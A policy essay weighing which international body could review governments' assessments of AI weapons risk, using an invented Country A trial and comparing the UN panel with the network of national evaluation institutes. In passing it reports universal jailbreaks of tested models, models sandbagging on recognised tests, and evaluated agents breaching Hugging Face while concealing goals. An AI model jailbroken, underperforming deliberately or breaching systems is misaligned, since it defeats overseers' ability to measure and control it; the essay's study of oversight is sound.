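# Which international body could review national assessments of AI weapons risk

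## What a reviewing body would do and what it needs from its host

A national AI weapons-risk assessment is a government's written judgement of how far AI models under its jurisdiction could help someone build or use weapons of mass destruction, or carry out serious cyberattacks. Governments give this kind of work many titles and keep some of it secret. In an early American example, the Department of Homeland Security published a report to the president in 2024 on AI and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk. President Biden had asked for an assessment in an executive order the year before, according to Axios' *DHS* (2024).

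No international body checks national assessments of AI weapons risk. Several could in principle do so through expert review, where the reviewers are specialists who did not write the assessment and do not answer to the government that did. These specialists need a host organisation to appoint or house them, receive and protect the files, and issue the result.

### What an assessment contains

Most of the testing behind an assessment concerns uplift, which is how much more successful a person is at a harmful task with an AI model than with other available tools. A person's first attempt at a task would affect their second, so testers compare two groups, one with the model and one with, for example, only the internet.

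The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, is a good guide to the evidence a reviewing body would examine. The institute, a government body, had by then tested more than 30 models. For chemistry and biology, it put two private sets of over 280 open-ended questions each to both the models and PhD-level experts. It also had models write laboratory protocols, the step-by-step instructions for an experiment, and marked them out of ten. A mark below five meant that the protocol lacked at least one essential component. Staff then tested some of the protocols in a laboratory. In one uplift study, people with no scientific background wrote protocols for recovering a virus. Those with a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible one, compared with those who had only the internet (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9). For cyberattacks, the institute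 sets up a mock network and counts how many stages of an attack a model can complete.

Safeguards need testing too, because a model may contain dangerous information that only its refusals keep from users. The institute's staff found a universal jailbreak, a method of bypassing refusals across a range of harmful requests, in every system they tested. This took ten minutes of expert effort for one model and more than seven hours for another released six months later.

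To reach a verdict from these measurements, someone has to decide which attackers matter, whether a written protocol is a fair proxy for laboratory work, and how much help is too much. The institute warns that its tests leave out some of the factors that determine real-world harm, and that it may underestimate what models can do. A reviewer could therefore accept every number in an assessment and still dispute the conclusion.

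### Who does this work today

Britain and the United States have both assigned national assessments of AI weapons risk to evaluation institutes. The British institute has lately become more open, and the American one less. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*, the institute used to share its results mainly with other parts of government and AI companies. The trends report was its first public analysis of those results.

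Its American counterpart is the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), a small Commerce Department office called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) until recently. It has agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI to test models before release, and older, renegotiated ones with Anthropic and OpenAI, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). *US to evaluate upcoming models* explains that the tests focus on cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. In June 2026 the administration stopped the centre from publishing its model assessments, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*.

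An executive order of the same month, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), moved part of the work into a classified process for measuring the cyber capabilities of models. The Director of the National Security Agency decides which models cross the threshold, and developers may voluntarily give the government access to those models for up to 30 days before wider release. The order does not mention chemical or biological weapons. Forlini (2026), in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, reported that the White House had no plans to publish its framework for vetting models, so foreign governments cannot examine even the method.

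Developers also test their own products. OpenAI rates its models against "High" and "Critical" cybersecurity thresholds that it set itself, according to Biometric Update's *Who sets the rules for AI agent identity and accountability?*. In 2025 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all tightened their precautions because they could no longer rule out that their models would help people with little scientific background develop biological weapons, according to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*. A government with a small testing office will probably rely on companies' ratings of their own models, though these are not national assessments.

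No treaty requires a state to submit any of this for outside review, but some world leaders have recently called for an international institution that could verify such claims.

### Why other states might want a second look

The government that writes the assessment often has an interest in a mild verdict, which keeps a national champion's product on sale and avoids a fight with the company. It may also believe that it is in a strategic race and must not slow down. Transformer notes that the American centre is in the awkward position of looking for dangers from inside a department whose mission is economic growth. In Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026), two unnamed former officials said that the centre's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics worry that the centre's findings could be altered or muted to suit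 the industry, while others think that closeness to the president could bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money. Nobody quoted in the article claims to have seen a doctored finding, but outsiders have little chance of spotting one while the centre publishes nothing.

Funding raises a similar problem for Britain's new AI Biosecurity Lab, whose tasks include ensuring that AI does not help anyone build a biological weapon. The lab will receive £100 million from the government and up to £200 million from OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA*. Two thirds of its money could therefore come from companies whose models are an obvious subject for its research.

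A government assessing a rival's models faces the opposite temptation. In April 2026 CAISI, as it was then called, evaluated the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro and put it about eight months behind the frontier. The *CAISI Letter* (2026) from Senator Budd's office praised the centre for publicising such comparisons and for helping American businesses avoid unsafe Chinese platforms. The measurements may well be right, but Beijing has little reason to take them on trust, and Washington would be unlikely to accept a Chinese report on an American model.

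The people at risk from an AI model often live outside the country that assesses it. University of Cambridge researchers found that Boko Haram militants had used American and Chinese AI tools to design explosive devices, among other purposes, according to The Irish Times' *Artificial intelligence* (2026). Those were conventional weapons, but the effects of a biological weapon could also cross borders. The Australian prime minister confirmed in September 2026 that an OpenAI agent had reached non-public files on his country's Medicare statistics portal, though a government review found that it had not accessed sensitive personal data. The scientist Yoshua Bengio told the UN Security Council that month that individual countries cannot contain the risks of frontier AI, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026).

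A severe verdict can also do harm abroad. In June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to its models Fable 5 and Mythos 5 because it was concerned about a reported way around the safeguards. The company could not verify nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone for 18 days. Biometric Update notes that the episode raised questions about the evidence behind the order and how anyone could review it.

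An honest government can also get its assessment wrong. Brent and McKelvey (2025) argue in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* that many safety assessments put too much weight on tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people learn only by doing. They say such assessments, together with inadequate benchmarks, may create a false sense of security. However, a 2026 trial found that AI gave novices no significant help with real laboratory tasks. An assessor's conclusion may depend heavily on whether the test stops at a written protocol or includes laboratory work, and a foreign government would want to know which kind of test was used.

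### Country A's file and four kinds of result

An invented case makes the choices easier to follow. Country A reports that model M gives novices little help with a biological weapons task. Its file has four parts:

1. a public summary;
2. the methods and the list of tasks;
3. the raw trial data, with transcripts of what the novices asked and what M answered;
4. access to M itself, with any classified intelligence that Country A relied on.

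Only the public summary is safe to share. A reader could learn from the task list which steps towards a weapon the government considers hardest, and the British institute withholds the details of its high-risk tasks for fear of misuse. Publication can also spoil a test, because developers may train later models on the questions. For this reason, Scale AI, an American company, withheld the data for a chemistry benchmark that it developed with CAISSI, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*. The transcripts could be more dangerous than the task list, because if M did help somebody, they include that help.

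Reviewers could do four different things with this material. The ladder below is a device for comparing hosts and has no official standing.

| Output | What the reviewers deliver | What they need from Country A | What they might conclude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthesis | A summary of what published research shows, without a verdict on any one country | Nothing beyond the public summary | Studies disagree on how much current models help novices |
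| Method review | A finding on whether a named state's assessment used sound methods | The methods and task list | Country A chose a fair comparison group but gave novices too little time with M |
| Adequacy finding | A finding on whether the evidence supports the conclusion the named state drew | The raw data and transcripts, and probably access to M | The trial does not support the words "little help" |
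| Compliance finding | A finding that a named state has or has not met an international obligation | Potentially the whole file, and a rule to measure it against | Country A has failed to meet its obligation to assess M properly |

The step from synthesis to method review is mainly political, because the reviewers now name a country. The step from method review to adequacy finding is harder to see. Suppose Country A divided 40 novices at random into two equal groups, and five of the 20 with M completed the task, compared with four of the 20 without it. The odds of success were 5 to 15 with M and 4 to 16 without it, a ratio of 1.33. That ratio suggests M helped little, but the groups are so small that the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.3 to 5.9. M could have cut a novice's odds by more than two thirds or raised them almost sixfold, and the interval includes the ratio of 4.7 from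 the British protocol study. Method reviewers could approve the random assignment, the comparison and the choice of task, and note that the groups were small. They would need a mandate for adequacy findings to say that Country A's conclusion does not follow.

The transcripts might also show that M refused most of the novices' questions. In that case, the trial measured M's safeguards and gave Country A little evidence about M's knowledge. The finding of "little help" would then hold only until somebody found a jailbreak. A reviewer who saw only the methods and task list could easily miss this.

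A reviewing body could not yet judge compliance, because states have accepted no obligation to assess their models or to meet any particular standard when they do. States would first have to agree on such an obligation, or agree that a treaty they have already joined contains one.

### What a host needs

Five tests apply to every candidate. The first is mandate, or whether the organisation's founding documents allow it to work on both AI and the weapons in question. Many bodies have a mandate for only one of these and would need a new decision from their members to work on the other.

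The host would need both the United States and China as members, because most frontier developers are based there. It would also need members beyond those two and their partners, because otherwise the countries that bear much of the risk would have no say.

Expertise is scarce because the work needs people who can test an AI model and people who understand weapons, and the two groups have to talk to each other. The American centre has an annual allocation of only $10 million, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to the Associated Press. Transformer, which also counts a government loan, puts the ratio at nearly six to one. An international host would recruit from the same small pool as both bodies.

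Security means that the host can receive the sensitive parts of Country A's file and keep them from leaking, under rules for secret files that the states involved will accept. A host that only writes syntheses hardly needs it.

The last requirement is the authority to judge a named state, which is easy to confuse with mandate. A body may have a mandate to study AI and biological weapons but no right to announce that Country A got its assessment wrong. Even a body that formally has this right may lose the cooperation that the rest of its work depends on if it uses it.

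There are six candidates, if having no international host counts as one:

- The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (the UN Panel) is a group of 40 experts that the General Assembly created in August 2025, and its first publication was the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report* of July 2026.
- The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (the Network), which was the International Network of AI Safety Institutes until December 2025, brings together national evaluation bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute.
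- The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) carries out the Chemical Weapons Convention, and its Director-General takes advice on science and technology from an independent Scientific Advisory Board.
- A body under the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) would have to be largely new, since that treaty bans biological weapons but has no verification organisation, only a small UN office in Geneva, the Implementation Support Unit.
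- A new institution could have a mandate written for the purpose, once states had agreed to found and fund it.
- Governments could also keep review to themselves, and share their files only with the allies they already trust with secrets.

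## The case for the UN scientific panel on AI

The UN Panel is already at work, so Country A would not have to wait for states to found an organisation, choose its experts and agree on who pays. Every UN member state has a vote in the General Assembly, which created the panel. The panel is also the only standing UN body with a mandate to assess the capabilities and risks of AI regularly, according to its preliminary report (Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, 2026).

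The panel's 40 members are nationals of 37 countries. The United States, China and Germany have two each, and the others include a Russian, an Iranian, an Israeli, an Indian and a Pakistani. Washington opposes the panel, but with this membership it would find it hard to dismiss the panel as a Chinese project, as Beijing would to dismiss it as an American one. Members serve in their personal capacity, and each has promised not to seek or accept instructions from any government. UN officials do not review or approve the findings, according to a press release from the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026).

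The panel has also worked quickly. The General Assembly appointed the members in February 2026, and they first met in March. Their preliminary report appeared in July, after more than 60 virtual meetings and one three-day meeting in person.

### What the Assembly allowed the panel to do

The panel's powers come from UN General Assembly resolution 79/325, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025). Its central clause calls for scientific assessments "synthesizing and analysing existing research" on the opportunities, risks and impacts of AI. This covers synthesis, the lowest of the four kinds of result in the ladder above. It does not authorize the panel to run its own trial of model M, and Country A's unpublished transcripts are hardly "existing research" in the ordinary sense.

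The word "analysing" gives the panel more scope. Any competent literature review comments on weak studies, so if Country A published its trial, the panel could point out that 20 novices per group is too few. That would be a small review of the trial's methods, which the panel could arguably write now.

The annual report must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", so the panel may not tell Country A to withdraw M. An adequacy finding, such as "the trial does not support the words 'little help'", is a statement about evidence and prescribes nothing, but a government in the middle of a public argument about M would probably take it as an instruction. The panel also cannot make compliance findings, because its role is "scientific rather than regulatory" (UN News, 2026).

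The Assembly asked for one summary report a year, with thematic briefs whenever the panel considers them necessary. The next annual report will inform a UN meeting on AI governance in May 2027, according to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. By then Country A's developers may have replaced M, so a review would make more sense as a brief.

No more than two of the panel's 40 members may share a nationality or an affiliation. American and Chinese nationals therefore hold only four seats, although most frontier developers are based in the United States and China. This is mostly an advantage for a reviewing body, because it leaves plenty of reviewers from other countries.

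The panel's funding is a weaker point. The Assembly told the Secretary-General to support the panel "within existing resources and mandates", and encouraged states, companies and foundations to make voluntary contributions, which the UN must disclose. The panel lists Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund as donors, and its secretariat acknowledges that the panel could not have done its job without them. Three people helped edit and draft the preliminary report, alongside nine rapporteurs from other parts of the UN system, none of them from a disarmament body. Such a staff can support a literature review but could not check several governments' raw trial data. The resolution would not stop the developer of M from donating, although the donation would be public.

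The Assembly may reconsider the panel's terms of reference at its eighty-second session, which opens in September 2027, before the first members finish their three-year terms. That session is the obvious time to propose that the panel review national assessments. The panel has written that it "stands ready to take on new tasks as set by Member States". The Assembly could add this task by a vote that no state can veto, without a treaty for parliaments to ratify, but it could not oblige a country to hand over its assessment.

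### Civilian models and the non-military limit

The resolution's preamble limits the panel's activities to the non-military domain. This limit would immediately affect any review of weapons risk assessments, so its exact wording matters. Negotiators tightened the wording during the talks.

The earliest of three drafts on the UN's website is the second revision of the United Nations' *Terms of Reference and Modalities for the Establishment and Functioning*. It mentions the non-military domain only to describe the Global Digital Compact, the 2024 agreement in which UN members decided to create the panel. In the third revision of the United Nations' *Terms of Reference*, the negotiators wrote that the resolution itself "focuses on" non-military AI. They extended the limit to the activities of the panel in the United Nations' fourth revision, and the Assembly adopted that wording unchanged. They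 also rewrote other clauses that matter to a host:

| Text | Non-military wording | Disclosure of conflicts of interest | Cap on members | Review at the eighty-second session |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second revision | Describes only the Global Digital Compact | Encouraged | None | Mandatory |
| Third revision | The resolution "focuses on" non-military AI | Required | Two per nationality | Optional |
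| Fourth revision | The resolution and the panel's activities "are limited to" the non-military domain | Required | Two per affiliation | Optional |
| Adopted text | Same as the fourth revision | Required | Two per nationality or affiliation | Optional |

Under the third revision, a panel that studied weapons could have argued that a resolution's focus does not restrict what its experts examine. The final wording rules out that argument. A lawyer might still object that the limit appears in the preamble, which normally guides how a resolution is interpreted, and not in the numbered paragraphs, which contain its decisions. The panel has not made this objection and treats the limit as explicit and binding.

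The better argument for including civilian models relies on the rest of the sentence, which excludes "artificial intelligence for military purposes". Whether a system has a military purpose depends on what its builder or user intends. The developer of M sells it for office work and research, and a novice who asks it about a pathogen has a criminal purpose, so neither has a military purpose.

The panel reads its mandate similarly. Its preliminary report lists the malicious use of chemical and biological technologies by non-state actors among the subjects that need more evidence, but places these risks outside the mandate "to the extent that they concern military domain". Country A's trial with novices therefore falls within the mandate, while a test of whether M could help a foreign army's weapons laboratory does not.

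In practice this line would be hard to draw. A single assessment may cover novices, trained scientists and state programmes, often with the same model and many of the same tasks, so the panel would have to review part of it and ignore the rest. Assessments of cyberattack risk would be even harder to divide, because state hackers and criminals exploit the same software flaws. A government that wanted to keep the panel out could also argue that an assessment is military because a military agency did it, even if the model is civilian. For example, the director of the National Security Agency, which belongs to the Defense Department, rules on the cyber capabilities of American models.

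The Assembly could settle the matter with one sentence in 2027, for example by confirming that the panel may study the misuse of civilian models whoever the user is. States with military AI programmes would scrutinise that sentence, because they recently worked through several drafts to keep military uses out of the panel's mandate.

### What the panel has published

The panel is cautious about weapons in its preliminary report. It writes that, according to the studies it reviewed, AI is progressively lowering the expertise needed to develop and deploy bioengineered agents. But it adds that the actual extent of the risk, and the conditions under which it could lead to a deliberate pandemic, "remain poorly understood", and it lists this among the subjects on which it cannot yet draw confident conclusions. This synthesis is useful for showing readers that experts are unsure, but it doesn't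 show whether Country A was right about M.

The panel had more evidence on cyberattacks. It describes how Anthropic's Mythos model found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. The flaw let a remote attacker crash a machine with two malformed packets. Developers of Mozilla's Firefox browser had used advanced models to look for flaws, and the browser's security fixes rose from about 20–30 a month in 2025 to 423 in April 2026. Most of this evidence comes from the companies, a problem the panel discusses at length elsewhere in its report.

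The panel argues that developers know far more about their systems than anyone else and largely design the safety tests they must pass. Government experts mainly see the test data that companies choose to share. Without independent assessment like that for medicines and aircraft, the public depends largely on developers' goodwill. Models may also recognise a test and deliberately do worse on it, and some methods for catching this need access to a model's internal workings, which companies rarely give to outsiders. A national assessment that relies on a company's data has all these weaknesses. The panel has therefore made the general case for outside review, although it wrote about companies, not governments.

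Its most important finding for the choice of a host is that most countries, including many advanced economies, lack the technical expertise to assess frontier models. If Country A publishes a reassuring summary, most of its neighbours cannot check it. Those with an ally that has a testing institute could ask that ally, but the answer might reflect the ally's interests. A panel with members from every region would offer them an opinion from people they had some part in choosing. However, the panel, like many of its members' governments, has no testing laboratory and would depend on others for any measurement of M.

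The second publication of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI shows that the panel will comment on a single event. In September 2026 it released its first thematic brief, *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, in an unedited advance version. The brief discusses an incident that summer in which agents that OpenAI was evaluating breached Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The panel said the immediate lesson was that somebody had overlooked basic cybersecurity practices. Its graver worry was that current training methods can lead agents to adopt goals of their own and conceal what they do. The panel did not predict a severe loss of control, but it warned against taking that uncertainty as reassurance.

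Neither publication is known to contain a verdict on a government's assessment of weapons risk. In the preliminary report, the panel names states when it gives facts such as the American (75%) and Chinese (15%) shares of computing power in the largest AI clusters. It is more reluctant to name them where a fact might embarrass someone. A passage on deepfakes and elections describes several incidents without naming the countries, and only a footnote identifies the court that annulled a presidential election as Romania's. The press release on the thematic brief criticises safeguards and training methods but contains no judgement of any state.

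The brief is still the best evidence that the panel could do more than summarise. The panel took one incident at OpenAI, compared it with wider research and published a critical account within about two months. A method review of Country A's assessment would require similar skills, but criticising Country A could be politically harder because, unlike OpenAI, it has a vote in the General Assembly.

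### Objections and replies

Panel members serve part-time. The resolution provides no salaries, and at least one member, Joëlle Barral, is an executive at Google DeepMind, according to The Straits Times' *UN AI experts warn against ‘apocalyptic’ rhetoric on risks*. Scientific journals also rely on part-time reviewers, and the panel's members have committed to "participate substantially". The panel can also set up working groups. These arrangements are good enough for method reviews, where the reviewers read a protocol and a task list. They are poorly suited to adequacy findings, because somebody would have to read the novices' messages to M, and 20 novices could easily leave thousands.

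A more serious gap is in specialist knowledge of biological and chemical weapons. The Assembly chose members for their expertise in AI and related fields, and the panel describes its range as technical and applied AI, safety, infrastructure, policy and ethics. That description does not include specialists in pathogens or nerve agents. The resolution lets the panel consult outside experts, but only "informally", and a government might reasonably ask who they were before accepting their view of a biological weapons task. A formal working group with named specialists would be better, but would probably need a clearer mandate.

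The panel also has no right to demand files. Its defenders can reply that governments might volunteer them, because a favourable review would make an assessment more credible abroad, and that once a few governments with strong assessments had done so, others would ask why Country A had not. This pressure works only if withholding a file suggests that the assessment is weak. But a government can always give the respectable reason that the file could help somebody build a weapon, and Country A could say this whether its trial was excellent or dreadful. Even a willing government would first want to know which UN rules on confidential documents applied, because the resolution has no provisions on secret material.

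Candidates must disclose their financial, professional and personal interests when they are nominated, and members must keep their disclosures up to date. The Assembly did not require members with a conflict of interest to step aside. It also did not require the UN to publish the disclosures, though the UN must publish donations. Under these rules, an employee of Google DeepMind could help judge an assessment of a Google model or a competitor's.

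This objection is the easiest to answer. Few people understand frontier models without having worked with the companies that build them, so a panel free of all such ties would know less. For each review, the panel could instead exclude nationals of the country concerned and employees of the model's developer. Because of the cap, this would remove at most four people and leave at least 36. Excluding employees of rival developers would remove a few more.

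Political dependence is harder to fix. The states whose assessments the panel reviewed would also appoint its next members and decide its future terms of reference, and three governments currently help to pay for it. Climate science bodies with a similar mandate have avoided judging individual states. The panel's defenders could answer that depending on nearly 200 governments is safer than depending on one, since no single state can dismiss a member or block a finding. Country A could also reply in public at the Assembly's meetings. The Assembly may hear updates on the panel's work up to twice a year, and it met informally for a briefing on the panel on 19 June 2026, according to a transcript from the United Nations (2026). But no one would know whether these protections worked until the panel had published its first critical review of a powerful state, and if they failed, the panel could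 lose the role it already has.

### Writing the method for other reviewers

The panel could avoid most of these difficulties by taking a more modest role. It could publish a common method for sound assessments of weapons risk and leave other reviewers to apply it to individual states. It would then need no secret files and would not judge any state itself. Its wide membership would help most in this role, because the United States and China would each see a method from the other's institutes as a rival's rules.

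The preliminary report notes that countries have no comparable standards for evaluating AI. The panel could first address the size of trials. Suppose that 20% of novices complete a task without M. By the standard formula, a trial needs about 80 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 40%, at the usual 5% significance level. Country A had 20 in each group, so its trial could have missed a doubling of the success rate. Anyone with the public summary and the common method could work this out, including officials in a country with no testing institute.

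A common method could also ask assessors to report:

- whether they tested M with its safeguards on, off or both;
- whether the novices completed laboratory work or only wrote a protocol;
- which tools M could use, since the panel argues that assessors should test the whole deployed system and not the model alone;
- how they checked that M was not deliberately underperforming;
- who paid for the trial and who supplied the data.

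Most of this fits the panel's present mandate. A thematic brief on how to measure uplift would synthesise existing research, and the panel already plans one on AI governance instruments and how to evaluate their effectiveness. The requirement to be "non-prescriptive" would affect the brief's wording more than its content. The panel could state that a trial of 20 people per group will often miss a doubling of the success rate, and a national institute or a treaty body could use that finding to set a minimum trial size. The panel would have to update the brief often, because tests quickly become outdated as models improve, and it would still need outside specialists in chemistry and biology.

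One serious limit of the role is that a public method cannot specify which weapons tasks to test, since those have to stay secret. It can still cover the design of a trial, its statistics and what the assessor must report. Country A could follow every published rule and still reach a mild verdict by choosing tasks that M happens to do badly, and only a reviewer who had seen the task list would notice.

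## The case for the network of national AI evaluation institutes

A reviewer who sees Country A's task list must still be able to tell a hard task from an easy one. Staff at national evaluation institutes learn this by testing advanced models, and the Network already brings together ten such institutes and government offices. No other existing candidate can call on so many people who carry out these assessments themselves.

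### Reviewers who run their own tests

The UK AI Security Institute is the best-funded government agency that regularly evaluates powerful models, according to NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*. Its hardest cyberattack test so far is Zero Energy, a mock company network. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra took control of the target systems in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). The institute spent five months preparing the test, and a model solved it the first time staff used it, according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026).

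The institute's caveats are better evidence of its skill as a reviewer than the scores are. Its staff disclosed that a misconfigured router had given the models an easier start than intended, that they had switched off the models' safeguards, and that the mock company had no security team to respond to an attack. They also said that they had not measured how much the models would help a human attacker, and that better tools or a larger budget could improve the results. People who find such faults in their own test would know to look for them in Country A's.

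Two members have already evaluated the same model separately. The American centre estimated that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the frontier. The AI Security Institute, which tested only cyber capabilities, found that the model performed like closed frontier models released four to seven months earlier. Both estimates may be right, since they measure different things, but someone familiar with both methods would have to explain the difference to a foreign ministry.

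The institutes also share tools. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) reports that several national institutes use Inspect, the British institute's free software for running evaluations. If Country A used it too, reviewers could rerun its tests without first learning a new system. However, a fault in the shared software could mislead both the assessors and their reviewers.

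### A forum with no powers of its own

Ten members launched the Network in San Francisco on 21 November 2024: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. The membership was the same in July 2026. Its mission statement described the Network as a forum for technical expertise and set four priorities: research, testing, guidance and the inclusion of countries at all levels of development (International Network of AI Safety Institutes, 2024).

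Two of the plans in the statement come close to expert review. Members may share results from their domestic evaluations, and they intend to develop common approaches to interpreting tests. Both plans are qualified by "as appropriate" or "where appropriate", so each member decides what to share. Neither the statement nor the members' later announcements mention a legal personality, a budget, staff or a voting rule, and the Network appears to have none of them. Without them, it could not sign a confidentiality agreement with Country A or store Country A's file, and it would have no procedure for adopting a finding that one member opposes.

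In December 2025 the members met in San Diego, removed "safety" from the Network's name and focused its work on the science of measurement. Britain became Network Coordinator, according to the UK government's press release *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. The release describes a coordinator that helps shape the members' work, with no authority over them.

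The American member describes the Network in more political terms. NIST, the Commerce Department agency that houses the American centre, says in *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) that the centre takes part to further practices that "reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence". Beijing could quote that sentence in reply to any finding the Network made about a Chinese assessment.

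In early 2026 the network's members published a list of points they agreed on. Under the list, evaluators should state their aims before they start, explain their methods well enough for others to repeat the test, and report how uncertain the results are. The AI Security Institute's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* reports that the members had not settled whether every evaluation needs a risk model, meaning a theory of how what is measured could lead to real harm. A weapons-risk assessment is hard to do without one, because the same score means different things for a novice and for a trained virologist.

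The Network, which now shortens its name to NAAIMES, completed its first guidance document around its meeting in Seoul in July 2026. NAAIMES's *Best Practice* (2026) covers automated evaluations, in which software, often another language model, marks the answers. Most of the evidence in a file like Country A's is of other kinds:

| Evidence in a weapons-risk assessment | Treatment in the Network's guidance |
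|---|---|
| Question sets that software marks | Covered in detail |
| Trials that compare novices with and without a model | Left out, with a reference to work by RAND, an American research organisation |
| Specialised tasks that need expert judgement | Left out |
| Attempts to bypass safeguards | Left out, though evaluators should record whether safeguards were on |
| Multi-step tasks by AI agents, such as a cyberattack | Mostly left out, with guidance planned next |
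| What the results mean | Left out |

The part on automated tests would still help a reviewer. Evaluators usually adjust their prompts to get a model's best performance, and the score may be too high if they report results on the same questions they used to make those adjustments. Under the guidance, they should therefore adjust prompts on one set of questions, typically 70–80% of the total, and report results only on questions they had set aside. They should also keep complete logs, from which reviewers could see how often M had refused to answer.

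The network's members wrote the guidance for outside evaluators who work for businesses and governments, not for reviewers judging governments' own conclusions, although they may cover the missing subjects in later documents. The AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) reports that Canada's institute has argued for as much openness as possible, except for chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and cyber datasets and details of jailbreaks. Those exceptions cover much of what a reviewer of Country A's trial would need to see.

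### What the joint tests taught

The Network has run at least three joint testing exercises. The first took place in November 2024. Singapore, Japan and the United Kingdom led the second, in February 2025, which examined how well models follow safety rules in different languages, according to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025). The third and largest, whose results appeared in July 2025, tested AI agents, which use tools and carry out tasks in many steps.

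Singapore led the half of the third exercise that dealt with fraud and leaks of sensitive information. It used about 1,500 tasks in nine languages. Two models acted as agents and two others marked their behaviour, then speakers of each language marked it again. The marking models disagreed with the humans in about 23% and 28% of cases, and were more lenient in most languages, according to the AI Security Institute's *International joint testing exercise*. A reviewer of any national assessment that relies on automatic marking should therefore ask how many of the marks a person checked.

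Britain led the other half, which dealt with cybersecurity. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how the British, Australian and EU institutes gave two open models, E and F, a series of practice hacking puzzles. Each puzzle hides a string of text that the model must find. There were 79 puzzles in a set called Intercode and 40 harder ones in another called Cybench. The institutes began with identical settings and gave the models ten attempts at each puzzle. Each institute then varied different settings, such as the length of the attempt, the tools available, the wording of the instructions and the temperature, which controls how random a model's output is.

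The choice of puzzles mattered more than any of these settings. In one set of runs, E succeeded in 67.5% of attempts on Intercode and 10.5% on Cybench. A government could truthfully report either figure as E's success rate. Chance also affected the results. F solved 45 of the 79 Intercode puzzles on some attempts but not others, so an assessor who tried each puzzle only once could easily have misjudged F.

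Some failures had little to do with the models' abilities. In one puzzle, the instructions gave the wrong name for a file, which caused four of ten attempts to fail. Staff also searched the Intercode transcripts for signs of faults in the test environment, such as files that a model could not reach, and found them in 40% of F's failed attempts and 13% of E's. In the runs where E succeeded in 67.5% of attempts, F succeeded in 56.5%. If the same shares of faults applied to those runs, and every affected attempt would otherwise have succeeded, F would have scored about 74% and E about 72%, putting F ahead. That assumption is extreme, since some of the attempts would surely have failed anyway, but the calculation shows how wrong a reviewer could be after reading only the scores.

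Even the published accounts of the exercise disagree. Seah and colleagues found that E did worse at higher temperatures while F hardly changed. In its online summary, the AI Security Institute attributes the decline to F. The mistake did no harm, but someone who read only the summary could not have noticed it. Most of the world would be in that position with Country A's assessment, because they would have only the summary.

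No joint exercise is known to have included a chemical, biological or nuclear task. The hacking puzzles come closest to weapons risk, but they are far simpler than an attack on a defended company. The United States was a member throughout, and its centre had prepared the version of Cybench that the others used, but it does not appear among the participants in the second or third exercise.

The exercises also compared methods rather than verdicts. The participants concealed the names of the models and said the results were not their main interest. This made cooperation easier, but it also meant no institute had to publicly tell another government that its conclusion was wrong.

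### Members reviewing one another

The Network fails one of the five tests for a host because China is not a member. The separate US–China dialogue on AI does not change this. The existing members would have to agree to admit China, and the American member takes part to counter authoritarian influence. The wider world is also poorly represented, with Kenya the only African member and no members from Latin America or South Asia.

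The reviewers would be less independent than the UN Panel's members. The British institute, for example, is a directorate of a government department. Its staff do not answer to the American or Japanese government, so they could carry out expert review of either country's assessment. But they answer to British ministers, who may want a trade deal or a favourable review of Britain's own assessment in return. France's assessment would pose a special difficulty because France is both a member and part of another member, the EU. If both stood aside, eight members would remain.

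The real number of reviewers would be much smaller. Only three members ran the models in the cybersecurity exercise, though others translated tasks, checked marks or analysed transcripts. This work is useful, and the Network needs people who can test a model in Kiswahili or Korean, but that experience does not prepare them to judge a trial on recovering a virus. The UN Panel has found that most countries lack the expertise to assess frontier models, and some of the Network's members may be among them.

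The American centre should be one of the strongest members, but its leadership has been unstable this year. Its director lost the job within days of being hired in April 2026, his successor resigned a few months later, and the centre still had no permanent leader in November, according to the Associated Press.

The members could reduce favouritism by giving each assessment to three institutes and publishing any dissent. This would work better in a large network. If only four institutes could judge raw trial data, the other three would review every assessment that one of them submitted. Because each institute would judge all the others and be judged by them, reviewers might become lenient without anyone suggesting it.

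### How Washington cut off Britain's early access

Cavanaugh and Camilleri point out that the British institute also depends on companies to share their models voluntarily, because it has no legal power to demand them. The American centre began on similar terms, signing agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in 2024 that were not legally binding, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* (Jackson, 2024).

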